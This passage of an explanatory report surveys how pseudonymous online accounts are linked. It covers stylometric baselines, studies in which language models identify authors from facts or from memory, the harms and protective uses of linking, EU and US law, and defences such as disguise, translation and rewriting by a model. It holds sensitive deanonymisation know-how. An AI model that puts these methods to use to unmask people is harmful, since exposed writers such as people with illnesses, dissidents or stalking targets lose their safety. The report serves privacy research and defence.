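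| Test | Candidates | Baseline recall at 99% precision | Full method's recall at 99% precision | Full method's recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Between film subreddits | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Earlier to later Reddit posts | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

A recall of 45.1% at 99% precision means the system correctly linked about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five false links. But every search in the table had a matching account to find, so the system would make more false links in a pool where many people have no second account.

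Reasoning made the largest difference in the LinkedIn test, where recall at 99% precision was 4.4% with search alone. Many candidates may have a similar job in the same city, and a model that compares both summaries can rule out one whose university doesn't match. Reasoning also made the system less sensitive to pool size. As the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55% with reasoning and from 48% to 27% without it.

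The film test was much harder because nearly half of the users had discussed only one film in both places. For them, recall at 90% precision was 3%, compared with 48% for people who had discussed ten or more of the same films. Each extra detail that appears in both accounts makes a match easier to find, even one as harmless as an opinion about a film.

Lermen and colleagues also gave language models access to web search and asked them to find out who people were. Given cleaned summaries of 338 Hacker News accounts, the system correctly identified 67% of the owners and named the wrong person for 25 accounts. It identified only 9 of 36 Reddit users from a forum about software careers, many of whom had written little about themselves beyond general remarks on the profession. From partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, it appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers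 had to judge these matches themselves because the scientists had not revealed who they were.

### What the baseline measured

The near-zero results in the table's baseline column come from a method that compares lists of attributes and gives more weight to rare ones, not from word-frequency profiles. Lermen and colleagues adapted it from a 2008 method by Narayanan and Shmatikov, who had matched anonymised Netflix film ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

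For the LinkedIn test, each person became a list of 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, cities, employers and schools. The similarity of two people was:

similarity = total weight of the attributes they share / total weight of the attributes that either has

An attribute found in *c* accounts has a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*). Suppose two people both use Python, which 30,000 accounts mention, and both worked for a small firm that only nine accounts mention. One of them also lists London, which 5,000 accounts mention. With natural logarithms, the weights are 0.10 for Python, 0.43 for the firm and 0.12 for London, so the similarity is 0.53/0.65, or about 0.82. Most of it comes from the firm. If one person named the firm and the other only described it, the method would miss that match.

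The film baseline compared ratings and dates, and the baseline for earlier and later Reddit posts compared only which subreddits people had used. Neither counted ordinary words or measured style. *STEB* (2026) describes a baseline that is more common in authorship research, TF-IDF on four-character sequences, which the PAN authorship contests have used. Lermen and colleagues did not test it.

A word-frequency profile would probably have done badly in the LinkedIn test, because a list of jobs and schools contains little ordinary prose. It might have done much better on the split Reddit accounts. Almishari and colleagues got good results from counts of letter pairs in a Twitter pool of the same size, although randomly divided tweets are easier to match than posts at least a year apart. These results don't show how much of the language model's advantage would remain against a good word profile.

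The two kinds of evidence may also work well together. Lermen and colleagues point out that authorship researchers usually treat shared topics as a source of error, while their own system depends on them, and they suggest combining content with style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) does something similar by giving a language model measurements of style, and reports high accuracy in identifying who wrote news articles. Writers who hide only the facts they mention, such as the greyhound, or only their habits of style, such as always writing "whilst", are still exposed to the other kind of comparison.

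### Naming an author from one text

Some models can now identify a writer without a second account for comparison. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples, so they could rely only on what they had learned in training.

The strongest was Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. It named the right username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments. The result depended heavily on how active the person had been in that subreddit over the previous 12 months:

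| Posts and comments in the subreddit | Comments with the right username |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1 to 50 | 13% |
| More than 500 | 69% |

The model is unlikely to have memorised these comments, because people posted them after its stated knowledge cutoff of June 2026. However, that cutoff may not cover the later stages of training, and the model came out about ten days after the researchers had finished collecting the comments. An older model, Claude Opus 5.5, came out before any of the comments were posted and still gave the right username for 17% of them. Both models probably identified the commenters from earlier writing or from facts about them. The newer model identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that training data may include more from programming forums because AI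 companies want their models to write good code.

The most striking test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000, giving the model the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had chosen not to appear on the list, so the model was right on about nine in ten of the reviews it could have matched.

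In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), language models identified who wrote short anonymised scientific texts 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers under the same conditions. The candidate authors were experts in closely related fields, so knowing the general subject was not enough to identify the writer.

Desai and colleagues investigated what made authors identifiable. In a separate set of journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. The researchers also used 34 recent papers to test how far topic alone could explain the identifications. Asked to name a researcher in the field, Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time from five keywords and 53% of the time from the title and abstract. Asked to name an author from the full text, it was right 76% of the time. Subject knowledge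 therefore explains a large part of the result, but the full text contains further evidence, which could be technical detail, style or both.

The models' confidence also helped indicate which answers were right. Across the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Someone using only those answers could still identify many authors. However, the texts included stories by famous novelists as well as forum comments, so the same confidence may be less reliable for ordinary forum users.

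### What this means for people who post little

A model can recognise an author only if it has learned something about them. Desai and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they asked the models to rate how familiar each name or username was from 0 to 3. For the conference reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it had rated 0, but correctly named the author of 76% of reviews by people it had rated 3. On Reddit, these ratings were a better predictor of whether Opus 5.5 would identify someone than the person's recent activity was.

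More reasoning can partly make up for a model's limited exposure to an account. Among Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. This group had only about 19 accounts, so the exact figures are uncertain. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy rose from zero to 8%. Later models may therefore find it easier to identify someone whom today's models rarely recognise, even if that person posts nothing more.

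A model may be able to recognise the author of a short anonymous post, such as one from a throwaway account, if it has seen a great deal of that person's writing under another name. A person who has posted very little anywhere is mostly safe from this kind of recognition.

In the Reddit test, the model had to match new comments to the known accounts they came from, so the test did not directly examine linking two accounts. The conference reviews are closer to account linking, because the model had to identify who wrote private text from their public work. But a reviewer usually discusses the same specialist subject in public and in private, while the laboratory worker uses two accounts to keep subjects apart.

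Posting little also gives less protection against a system that searches for facts, because such a system depends more on how specific the posts are than on how many there are. Ten short comments are too few for a reliable word profile, and their author may not appear in any model's training data. If the comments mention a small town, an unusual job and a recent divorce, a web search may still identify the person.

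### Cost, explanations and reach

The methods have different practical strengths, so the newest is not always the best choice.

| | Word or character counts | Author embeddings | Matching disclosed facts with a language model | Naming an author from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Habits of word use, and topic unless the analyst removes it | Learned patterns of style and topic | Facts, interests and opinions | Anything the model has learned about the author |
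| Text needed | Often 1,000 words or more per account | Some results from a few posts, better with more | A few distinctive details in both accounts | One text, if the author is familiar |
| Cost | Very low | High for training, low for each search | Moderate, and higher with web search | Moderate for each text |
| Explanation | Exact contribution of each word | Little direct explanation | A list of matching details | Reasons that sound plausible and may be incomplete |
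| Who can be found | Anyone with enough text in the pool | Anyone in the pool, with weaker results for unfamiliar kinds of writing | People who disclose enough, in a pool or on the web | Only people the model knows about |

Khan and colleagues needed about 72 hours on two graphics processors to train their network. After that, comparing two accounts requires only a distance calculation, so the method can search very large pools of accounts. Web searches by Lermen and colleagues cost $1 to $4 per person. Checking every Reddit user at that price would be expensive, but a stalker with one target could easily afford it. Desai and colleagues paid about 20 cents per document to have Fable 5.2 judge whether a person or an AI had written it. Naming an author requires a similar form of answer, so it probably costs about the same.

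Explanations matter most when someone must check a match before acting on it. With word counts, an analyst can see how much a word such as "whilst" added to the score. *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) found that readable grammar features alone were less accurate than every neural network it tested. Combining the features with a neural network was about as accurate as using the networks alone, and part of each decision could be explained. That may be a reasonable compromise for an investigator, although the unexplained part could still contain an error.

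A language model can give reasons in ordinary sentences and quote the text. Desai and colleagues extracted the factual claims from four models' explanations for 2,000 conference reviews, and an automated check found support for 96% of those it could assess. But a true statement about an author does not prove that the author wrote the text, and it may not be why the model chose its answer. Matching facts are easier to check because a person can read both posts. Still, two people may have the same job and the same kind of dog, and a convincing explanation could make it harder to notice that nobody has ruled out the second person.

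## Who is harmed, and who uses linking for protection

Linking accounts can harm their owner if the link is correct, or somebody else if it is wrong. *SOBR* (Emmery, Miotto and colleagues, 2024) compares stylometry to face recognition, which also needs data about many people, collected mostly in public places. Both can be used to find one suspect or to build an index of everybody. Linking can also expose a fraudster or a harasser who has come back after a ban. There are fewer documented cases of harm or protective use than the amount of research might suggest.

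### How a correct link does harm

Some harm comes from joining facts that were harmless separately. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched supposedly anonymous hospital records to a voter roll and found the records of the governor of Massachusetts. Lermen and colleagues cite her later estimate that postcode, birth date and gender can single out 87% of the US population. Forum posts contain the same sort of detail, such as the laboratory worker's town and shift pattern.

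Sometimes membership in a forum is sensitive in itself. Anyone who posts regularly in a forum for people with bipolar disorder probably has the illness or lives with someone who does, even if they never say so.

A link can also help someone retaliate. Wyss and Overdorf (2026), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, point out that anonymous complaints about employers are common on Reddit, and that a company could compare a complaint with its own staff's writing. Someone who suspects that an acquaintance wrote a sensitive post could check the same way. Both searches start with a short list of candidates, so even weak evidence can be persuasive.

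Lermen and colleagues also warn of stalking, surveillance of dissidents and journalists, and scams tailored to the victim. They present these as possibilities. Documented cases of stalkers comparing writing styles to find a victim's other account are hard to find, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the victim may never learn how the stalker found the account.

Finally, people may stop speaking even if nobody has ever tried to link their accounts. The university employee whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed, for example, might stop criticising his employer altogether if he no longer trusted his separate account.

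### Cases in which writing was the evidence

Writing has been important evidence in a few famous cases, but these involved manifestos and novels rather than forum accounts. In 1995 US newspapers published the manifesto of the bomber Ted Kaczynski, and his brother recognised phrases from old family letters. An FBI profiler then compared the manifesto with a 1971 essay and concluded that the same person had almost certainly written both. The application for a search warrant included this comparison.

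The table compares this with other cases in which someone lost their anonymity.

| Case | What writing style contributed | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski's manifesto, 1996 | The first lead, and support for the warrant | Facts about the bombings and his life |
| *Primary Colors*, an anonymous political novel, 1996 | A literary scholar named the journalist Joe Klein, who denied it | Handwriting on a manuscript, after which Klein admitted it |
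| A crime novel by J. K. Rowling under a pen name, 2013 | Two academics' comparisons supported the claim | A tip to a newspaper, which came first |
| An English police officer's blog, 2009 | None known | A reporter got into the officer's email account |
| Silk Road, an illegal online market, 2013 | None in finding the founder | He had posted an email address containing his name |
| A forum for economists, 2024 | None | A flaw in how the site generated usernames |

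Lermen and colleagues report that researchers recovered the internet addresses behind 66% of posts on the economists' forum. Legal demands can also reveal who anonymous writers are. In 2009, a New York court ordered Google to identify a blogger who had insulted a model.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind of evidence someone really used. *The Times* told the High Court in London that its reporter had identified the police blogger from public information, and the court refused to stop the newspaper from naming him. His force gave him a written warning, and he deleted the blog. The break-in to his email account became public only in 2012.

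None of these people was exposed by comparing word frequencies between two pseudonymous accounts. Researchers and hobbyists have found real second accounts this way, including some on a credit-card forum that Afroz and colleagues studied. These findings are good evidence that the method can work, but they don't show how often anyone uses it to hurt people.

### Who gets the blame when a match is wrong

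According to later press reports, the scholar who correctly named Klein also wrongly concluded that a pseudonymous contributor to online discussions of a child's murder was a member of the victim's family. The contributor was a woman in another state who had taken an interest in the case.

Wyss and Overdorf tested whether mistakes like this affect some groups more than others. They studied Reddit users who stated their native language, gender or year of birth in the label beside their username. The language test included 411 people (161 native English speakers and 250 others), and the gender test included 6,982 (2,991 women, 2,842 men and 1,149 who described themselves as trans). For age, they compared people born in 1968–72 with people born in 1999–2003, with more than 160 in each group.

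They trained a classifier on about 5,000 words of each person's older comments and tested it on ten newer ones, each at least 128 words long. It had to choose among 4, 8 or 16 suspects. They then asked three questions.

The first question was whether the mix of suspects affects accuracy. Accuracy was roughly 80% to 89% with four suspects and 67% to 76% with sixteen, and Wyss and Overdorf concluded that the mix made little or no difference. That seems right for gender and language but less clear for age. Their fitted line for sixteen suspects falls by about 0.01 (1 percentage point) for each additional person from the older group. Even allowing for rounding, accuracy would be at least 8 percentage points lower for an all-older set than for an all-younger one. The age mix explained 19% of the variation in accuracy, so it could matter in practice.

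Next, they compared how often the classifier got each group's texts wrong when the true author was among the suspects, and found no statistically significant differences. This gives no sign that one group is easier to unmask or more often misjudged, though it doesn't prove that the rates are equal.

In the third test, the true author was not among the suspects, so every answer was a false accusation. The classifier now tended to choose people who resembled the author. It chose suspects of the author's gender more often than suspects of the other gender. With sixteen suspects it also favoured people of the author's generation, but with four it did not do so consistently. Texts by non-native speakers were more often assigned to other non-native speakers, and this tendency was stronger when all the non-native suspects shared a first language. The significance tests show that the pattern is unlikely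 to be chance, but they do not measure its size.

The third test is the most relevant to account linking, because the right person is often missing from the pool. If moderators of an English-language forum are looking for a banned troll whose first language is Russian, and the troll has not come back, a closest-match search will tend to return the forum's other Russian speakers. A Russian speaker on Hacker News noticed the same tendency in costco's search tool.

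The audit covered only English text, sets of up to sixteen suspects, and people who had written at least 6,280 words. Most of the non-native speakers reported a high level of English. Less fluent writers might be easier to confuse with each other, or their individual mistakes might make them easier to tell apart.

### The reaction on Hacker News

When costco released that tool in November 2022, the announcement drew 512 comments. The tool's author said the point was to show how easily one person could erode online privacy with a little Python and $8 of rented computing.

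Many people were delighted with the tool. They searched for themselves, read what the strangers in their results had written, and suggested using it to find friends or ghostwriters. Others were alarmed. One called it an "evil website" after it found an account they had forgotten. The person whose four accounts had appeared together was now choosing words carefully so that the tool would not link a fifth, and found this sad. Another said they had had to create a new account. These comments are some of the most direct evidence that linking discourages people from speaking freely, but they come from a few people who chose to comment, and nobody measured whether users posted less afterwards.

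One participant tried the tool on someone who had become notorious for an incident elsewhere and later disappeared from the site. Several of the matching accounts looked very much like the same person writing cautiously under new names. The participant found this much creepier than expected and kept the name private. Another reader said they found someone who fitted the description in only two guesses. A third posted a scrambled version of the username they suspected, and others began trying to unscramble it.

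The tool also produced wrong matches, including every account it listed for the site's moderator, who thought it had picked up accounts that often linked to old discussions. A person wrongly matched has no good way to prove that the other account isn't theirs. One user said that another account was not theirs, then added, "But then again that's what I'd say if I was." Someone else warned that an enemy could create an account imitating a victim's style.

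In a follow-up thread, *What are the implications of Hacker News alt accounts being revealed*, users argued about whether the tool should have been published. One compared publishing it to punching people in the face to show them they should learn kung fu. Another replied that the comparison works only if nobody was already attacking people's privacy, and that the tool was more like publicising which bicycle locks are easy to cut. Both had a point, because governments and large companies probably had better methods already, but a jealous colleague probably didn't. Hacker News also does not normally let people delete old accounts or comments, so the warning came too late for many users. Even checking carried a risk, because if someone searched for several of their own accounts, the site's operator could see that the searches came from the same internet address.

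### Finding people who abuse multiple accounts

Having several accounts is deceptive when one person uses them to pose as several people. Such accounts are called sockpuppets. On Wikipedia, for example, an interest group could use them to make it look as if many independent editors support its version of an article. People also use new accounts to get around bans, or to start again after cheating customers.

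Writing is useful evidence here because a banned user can get a new email address and internet connection in minutes, but may find it much harder to change their writing habits. Weerasinghe and colleagues cite a 2017 study of the comment service Disqus that combined language with activity and community features. Its method rated sockpuppet pairs as more alike than other pairs 91% of the time, on data with equal numbers of each.

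They also tried their method on real suspects, 7,318 accounts that had commented in WallStreetBets, a subreddit about share trading, around the time of the 2021 surge in GameStop's price. They found 205 pairs with very similar writing but had no independent way to confirm the matches. The accounts form almost 27 million pairs, so a false positive rate of one in 130,000 would be enough to produce 205 matches by chance. The list might be a good starting point for an investigator, but it would be a bad basis for banning anyone.

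The researchers then examined accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran a disinformation campaign around the 2016 US election. Style varied within individual accounts, which suggested that several people had shared each one. Shared accounts are a problem for linking, because a profile that mixes several writers' habits may match none of them. Coordinated campaigns may therefore be among the harder things to find by linking, even though finding them is one of the main reasons people give for using it.

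### Where acceptable use ends

Consent is the clearest safeguard, but it rarely applies outside research, since someone banned for harassment, for example, will not agree to a search for their other accounts. Researchers sometimes work without consent too. The scientists in Lermen and colleagues' interview test had not agreed to be identified, although the researchers named nobody and their university's ethics board approved the study.

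The purpose of a search matters too, but people can easily change it later. A platform that compares a new account with recently banned ones has a specific reason to look. If it keeps a profile of every user in case one becomes useful, a later owner or government could use those profiles against people who did nothing wrong. Emmery and colleagues oppose broad profiling outside controlled research, and share their data only under an agreement about its use. But they accept that tools for hiding an author's style could protect people with bad intentions.

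Researchers disagree about releasing code. Weerasinghe and colleagues published their code and trained models, so others can check the work and moderators can use it. Lermen and colleagues withheld theirs, arguing that a ready-made tool would make attacks trivial. Kaufman also withheld the code for *Linking Alt Accounts*. costco hesitated to publish for fear of making searches for linked accounts normal, and suggested that a very high similarity score combined with the use of Tor, software that hides a user's internet address, could be enough to justify a search warrant.

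Error rates and appeals matter because false matches can harm innocent users. The harm is small if a match leads a moderator to look at sign-in records. An automatic ban or a public accusation does much more harm, so it needs better evidence. Anyone accused should at least be able to see which accounts were compared and have a person review the decision. A platform with an appeals process can realistically offer this, but it is hardly possible when a stranger posts a list of suspected matches.

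### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A post can therefore be personal data even if it doesn't contain a name. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, including singling them out, given the cost, the time required and the available technology.

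In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities set out three tests for whether data are truly anonymous:

- Singling out: can someone isolate the records of one individual?
- Linkability: can someone connect two records about the same person?
- Inference: can someone deduce further facts about the person?

A lasting pseudonymous account makes its owner easy to single out because every post carries the same username. Linking a person's accounts is an example of linkability. Failing a test for singling out or linkability does not automatically make data personal, but the holder should then examine the risk of identification more closely.

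The EU Court of Justice clarified the definition of personal data in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key, and sent 1,104 comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

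The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people concerned. But the agency could identify them, so it had to judge its duty to inform them from its own position when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case was about a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which has the same definition of personal data.

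Applied to forums, the ruling suggests that the laboratory worker's posts are personal data for a platform that holds the worker's email address. For someone who has only the posts, they are personal data if that person could realistically identify the writer. Anyone who has named the author certainly holds personal data. As identification becomes easier, more pseudonymous posts will probably count.

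In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the lawyer Millendorf, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if someone else could. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the Commission presented the change as taking account of the Court's ruling. The EDPS replied that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

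The member states rejected the change and agreed in October on a position that keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). They would add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments there on data protection and online privacy. The current definition applies until the institutions agree.

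Opinion outside the institutions is also divided. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early draft that dropped several of the Commission's changes, but still called for the whole package to be rejected. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) lists the abandoned test as one of the Commission's main reforms and criticises regulators, saying they have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

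The GDPR has no general exemption for public posts. A company that links accounts needs a legal basis and normally has to tell the people concerned. The basis is often a "legitimate interest", which the company must weigh against those people's rights. The rules are stricter for health data, including inferred health information. They have an exception for facts that people have "manifestly made public", but it probably does not cover the laboratory worker, who wrote about the illness under a name chosen to keep it separate.

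These rules restrict private individuals much less. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so a colleague who compares two accounts at home and tells nobody may fall outside it. Publishing the result openly on the internet generally brings it under the GDPR, as the Court of Justice held in a 2003 case about a Swedish church volunteer's website, though journalists have exemptions. National laws on stalking and harassment may also apply. Enforcement is difficult because people who don't know about the search cannot complain about it.

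### US law

US law protects anonymous speech mainly against the government and the courts. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a fine on a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax, because the First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to remain anonymous.

This protection also limits lawsuits that try to unmask people online. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that someone who wants a platform to identify a poster must try to notify the poster, specify the statements at issue and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the poster's right to anonymity. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court adopted a simpler test that also requires substantial evidence. Other courts use variations of these tests.

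Someone who links accounts from public posts doesn't need a court order, so no judge applies such a test. The First Amendment doesn't restrict private individuals, and it often protects their right to publish true information, which can include the name behind an account. The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and California's privacy law excludes much publicly available information.

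Other laws apply to what people do with a link. Federal law prohibits stalking, including online, and someone falsely named as the owner of an account may be able to sue for defamation. Illinois lets victims sue anyone who publishes their identifying information to harm or harass them. An employer who quietly links an applicant's accounts and rejects the application may break none of these laws. Rejecting someone because of a disability such as bipolar disorder can be illegal discrimination, but the applicant would have to find out that this was the reason before they could challenge it.

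## Ways to make accounts harder to link

People who keep separate accounts can change what they post, how they write it, or both. Researchers have tested changes in writing style far more than changes in behaviour, mostly on essays of about 500 words. There is much less evidence about people who try to protect an account over several years.

### Posting less and keeping subjects apart

The simplest defence is to leave less text in each account, which makes the estimated word rates less reliable. Rao and Rohatgi's method found fewer true links when it had less text. Length also matters when a model names an author from memory. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the author of 14% of 29 stories under 500 words and 43% of 30 stories over 4,000 words, although better-known authors may have written more of the long ones.

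An attacker can partly make up for a shortage of text. A throwaway account with 500 words is too short to compare with another account in both directions, but the mixed training used by Overdorf and Greenstadt still works on it.

Discussing different subjects on each account removes another kind of evidence. The laboratory worker could avoid mentioning the greyhound, the town and the night shifts on the bipolar forum. In the film test by Lermen and colleagues, people with few films in common were much harder to match, though nobody in that test was trying to hide. The drawback is that the worker then couldn't ask the forum how to take medication around night shifts.

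Avoiding favourite phrases is easier, but it only works for habits the owner has noticed, which rarely include the use of function words.

Using posting times made linking more accurate in several of the tests described earlier. Account owners can easily avoid posting to two sites at the same moment, but changing their usual hours is harder because work and sleep limit when most people can post. Tests of people who deliberately changed their hours are hard to find.

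Deleting posts stops new visitors from reading them but does not remove copies already made. Desai and colleagues point out that deletion also leaves existing models unchanged, so a model that learned someone's writing habits from old posts can still recognise their new posts. Deletion may still be worthwhile because it reduces the text available to later collectors and models.

### Disguise and imitation

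In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) asked 45 people with no training in stylometry to hide their writing style. Each supplied at least 6,500 words of formal writing and then wrote two new pieces of about 500 words each. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to disguise their style, without advice on how to do so. In the other, they described their day in the style of Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of his novel *The Road*.

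The researchers tried to identify the writers with three classifiers. On the disguised essays, only the strongest classifier did better than chance. The imitations of McCarthy succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the classifier. The whole task took people only about an hour on average.

However, the study had no control group. It compared the disguised essays with each person's older writing, in which several samples often covered the same subject, making them easier to match. Wang, Juola and Riddell repeated the study with new volunteers in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026). They randomly assigned people to disguise their style, imitate McCarthy or write normally, and everybody wrote about their neighbourhood. They also put the normal essays through round-trip translation, in which software translates a text into another language and back.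 The table shows how often the strongest classifier identified the writer.

| Essay | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal writing | 49% | 37% | 32% |
| Disguise | 29% | 14% | 7% |
| Imitation | 35% | 22% | 19% |
| Translation through Japanese | 35% | 24% | 21% |
| Translation through German | 39% | 27% | 24% |
| Translation through German and Japanese | 40% | 29% | 25% |
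| Random guessing | 20% | 10% | 7% |

Disguise still worked well, but even undisguised writing on a new subject was much harder to identify than the original study's baseline suggested. Imitation worked less well than disguise, the reverse of the original result. The groups had only 17 to 27 people, and the quality of their writing varied greatly, so the ranking of the two methods may not be reliable.

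An attacker who expects people to disguise their writing can train a classifier on deceptive text. Overdorf and Greenstadt report that Afroz and colleagues showed such a classifier can detect disguise or imitation. It does not reveal who wrote the text, but it could draw attention to an account. Backes, Berrang and Manoharan note in *From Zoos to Safaris* (2016) that these detectors needed a lot of text per author and might do worse on short online posts.

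A disguise can also link accounts if the writer reuses it. Suppose the laboratory worker writes in the bipolar forum without capitals or apostrophes, and puts two spaces after every comma. This makes the account look less like the one in the staff forum. But if the worker later opens a third account for another private subject and uses the same disguise, the two disguised accounts will share a combination of habits that hardly anyone else has. In a likelihood-ratio comparison, that would count as strong evidence of a common owner. Using a different disguise for each account avoids this, but separate disguises are difficult to keep up through hundreds of posts.

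Imitating a real person can also direct suspicion at them, and language models make imitation easier. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and a subreddit and asked for two comments in that person's style. For 74 of the 166 accounts that the model rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the person imitated. The researchers did not test whether the imitations would fool people.

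### Tools that point out telling habits

Disguise is easier if writers know which habits to change. Kacmarcik and Gamon, in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity* (2006), proposed showing writers which features of their text most identify them. Brennan and colleagues report that 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift the attribution of the disputed *Federalist* papers from Madison to Hamilton. But Kacmarcik and Gamon changed the word counts rather than the essays, so nobody had to write readable prose that matched the new counts.

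*A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports that a technique called unmasking defeated attempts to disguise authorship by changing a few conspicuous words. The attacker trains a classifier to tell two texts apart, removes the features it found most useful, and repeats the process. If different people wrote the texts, accuracy falls slowly, because many smaller differences remain. A sudden fall suggests that the texts differ in only a few respects, as they would if one author had written both and changed a few words.

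Anonymouth, a program from Brennan and colleagues' research group, suggests words that a writer should use more or less often. It would suit someone preparing a single document, but Wang and colleagues report that nobody maintains it and it hardly runs on current computers. They found no maintained alternative that a non-technical person could use.

Software can also make the changes automatically. Backes and colleagues tested replacing words with synonyms, correcting spelling, altering special characters, and adding or removing misspellings. They measured how much each change reduced the importance of particular style features for identifying an author. These measurements help in choosing a countermeasure, but an attacker may rely on other features. Correcting "definately", for example, does not change sentence rhythm or function words.

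For the same reason, a text that fools one classifier may not fool another. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) therefore separates the classifiers that guide the rewriting from those the attacker uses. Whether the rewritten text keeps its original meaning also needs a separate test. *Effective writing style imitation via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019) used human judges and an automatic score for overlapping words and synonyms to check this.

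Both studies, like the one by Backes and colleagues, used the essays that Brennan and colleagues had collected from 45 people. Much of the evidence on automatic defences therefore comes from formal prose by the same small set of writers.

### Translation and rewriting by other people

Round-trip translation replaces words and rearranges sentences without any effort from the writer. Brennan and colleagues, who used an older kind of translation software, considered it ineffective because it lowered accuracy only slightly and often changed the meaning. With newer software, Wang and colleagues found that translating through Japanese helped about as much as imitation, but adding German made the result worse.

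The newer translations usually kept the meaning, but some were badly wrong. One writer's job as a drywall "installator" became drywall "information", and a sentence about two neighbours came back mentioning only one. Short, simple sentences sometimes came back unchanged. Misspellings could also survive. "Optomistic" went into German and back without correction, so someone who often makes that mistake could remain easy to recognise.

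Translating a text through more languages changes it further but also damages it more. *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014) translated a restaurant review through up to nine languages. The review still mentioned a queue running "all the way down the block" after three languages, but after nine the queue was "at the bottom of the box".

In the same study, paid workers rewrote reviews by hand. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) reports that these rewrites fooled a classifier better than translation did, and Wang and colleagues add that the rewrites also preserved the meaning better. But one reader noticed that a rewrite had left out the word "pretty" and called a server "smug", which made the review less kind. The writer must also show the text to a stranger, which may be unacceptable for a post about an illness. Online translators carry a similar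 risk. Wang and colleagues recommend that whistleblowers use only software that works offline.

Other tests measured how well translation hides a trait rather than an identity. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) describes a system that used translation to make text resemble the writing of the other gender, which reduced a gender classifier's accuracy from 82% to 43%. Human judges rated the fluency of the rewritten sentences at 2.81 out of 4. A competing system reduced accuracy to 40%, but its sentences scored 2.42 for fluency.

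### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can rewrite a post more fluently than a chain of translations. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to make authors' styles harder to identify while keeping the content, and produced two versions of each text. They then asked Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 to name the author of each version. The table shows how often the two models were right.

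| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Private peer reviews | Both, similar results | About 41% | About 15% |
| Public peer reviews | Both, similar results | 21–24% | About 15% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting helped most with private reviews and least with papers, probably because a paper's subject and results point to its authors whatever the wording. It also gave little protection to people the model knew well. Of 34 stories by very familiar authors, Opus 5.5 attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. These figures don't measure how much meaning the rewriting lost. They may also overstate the protection, because the attackers did not include Fable 5.2, the strongest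 model at naming authors.

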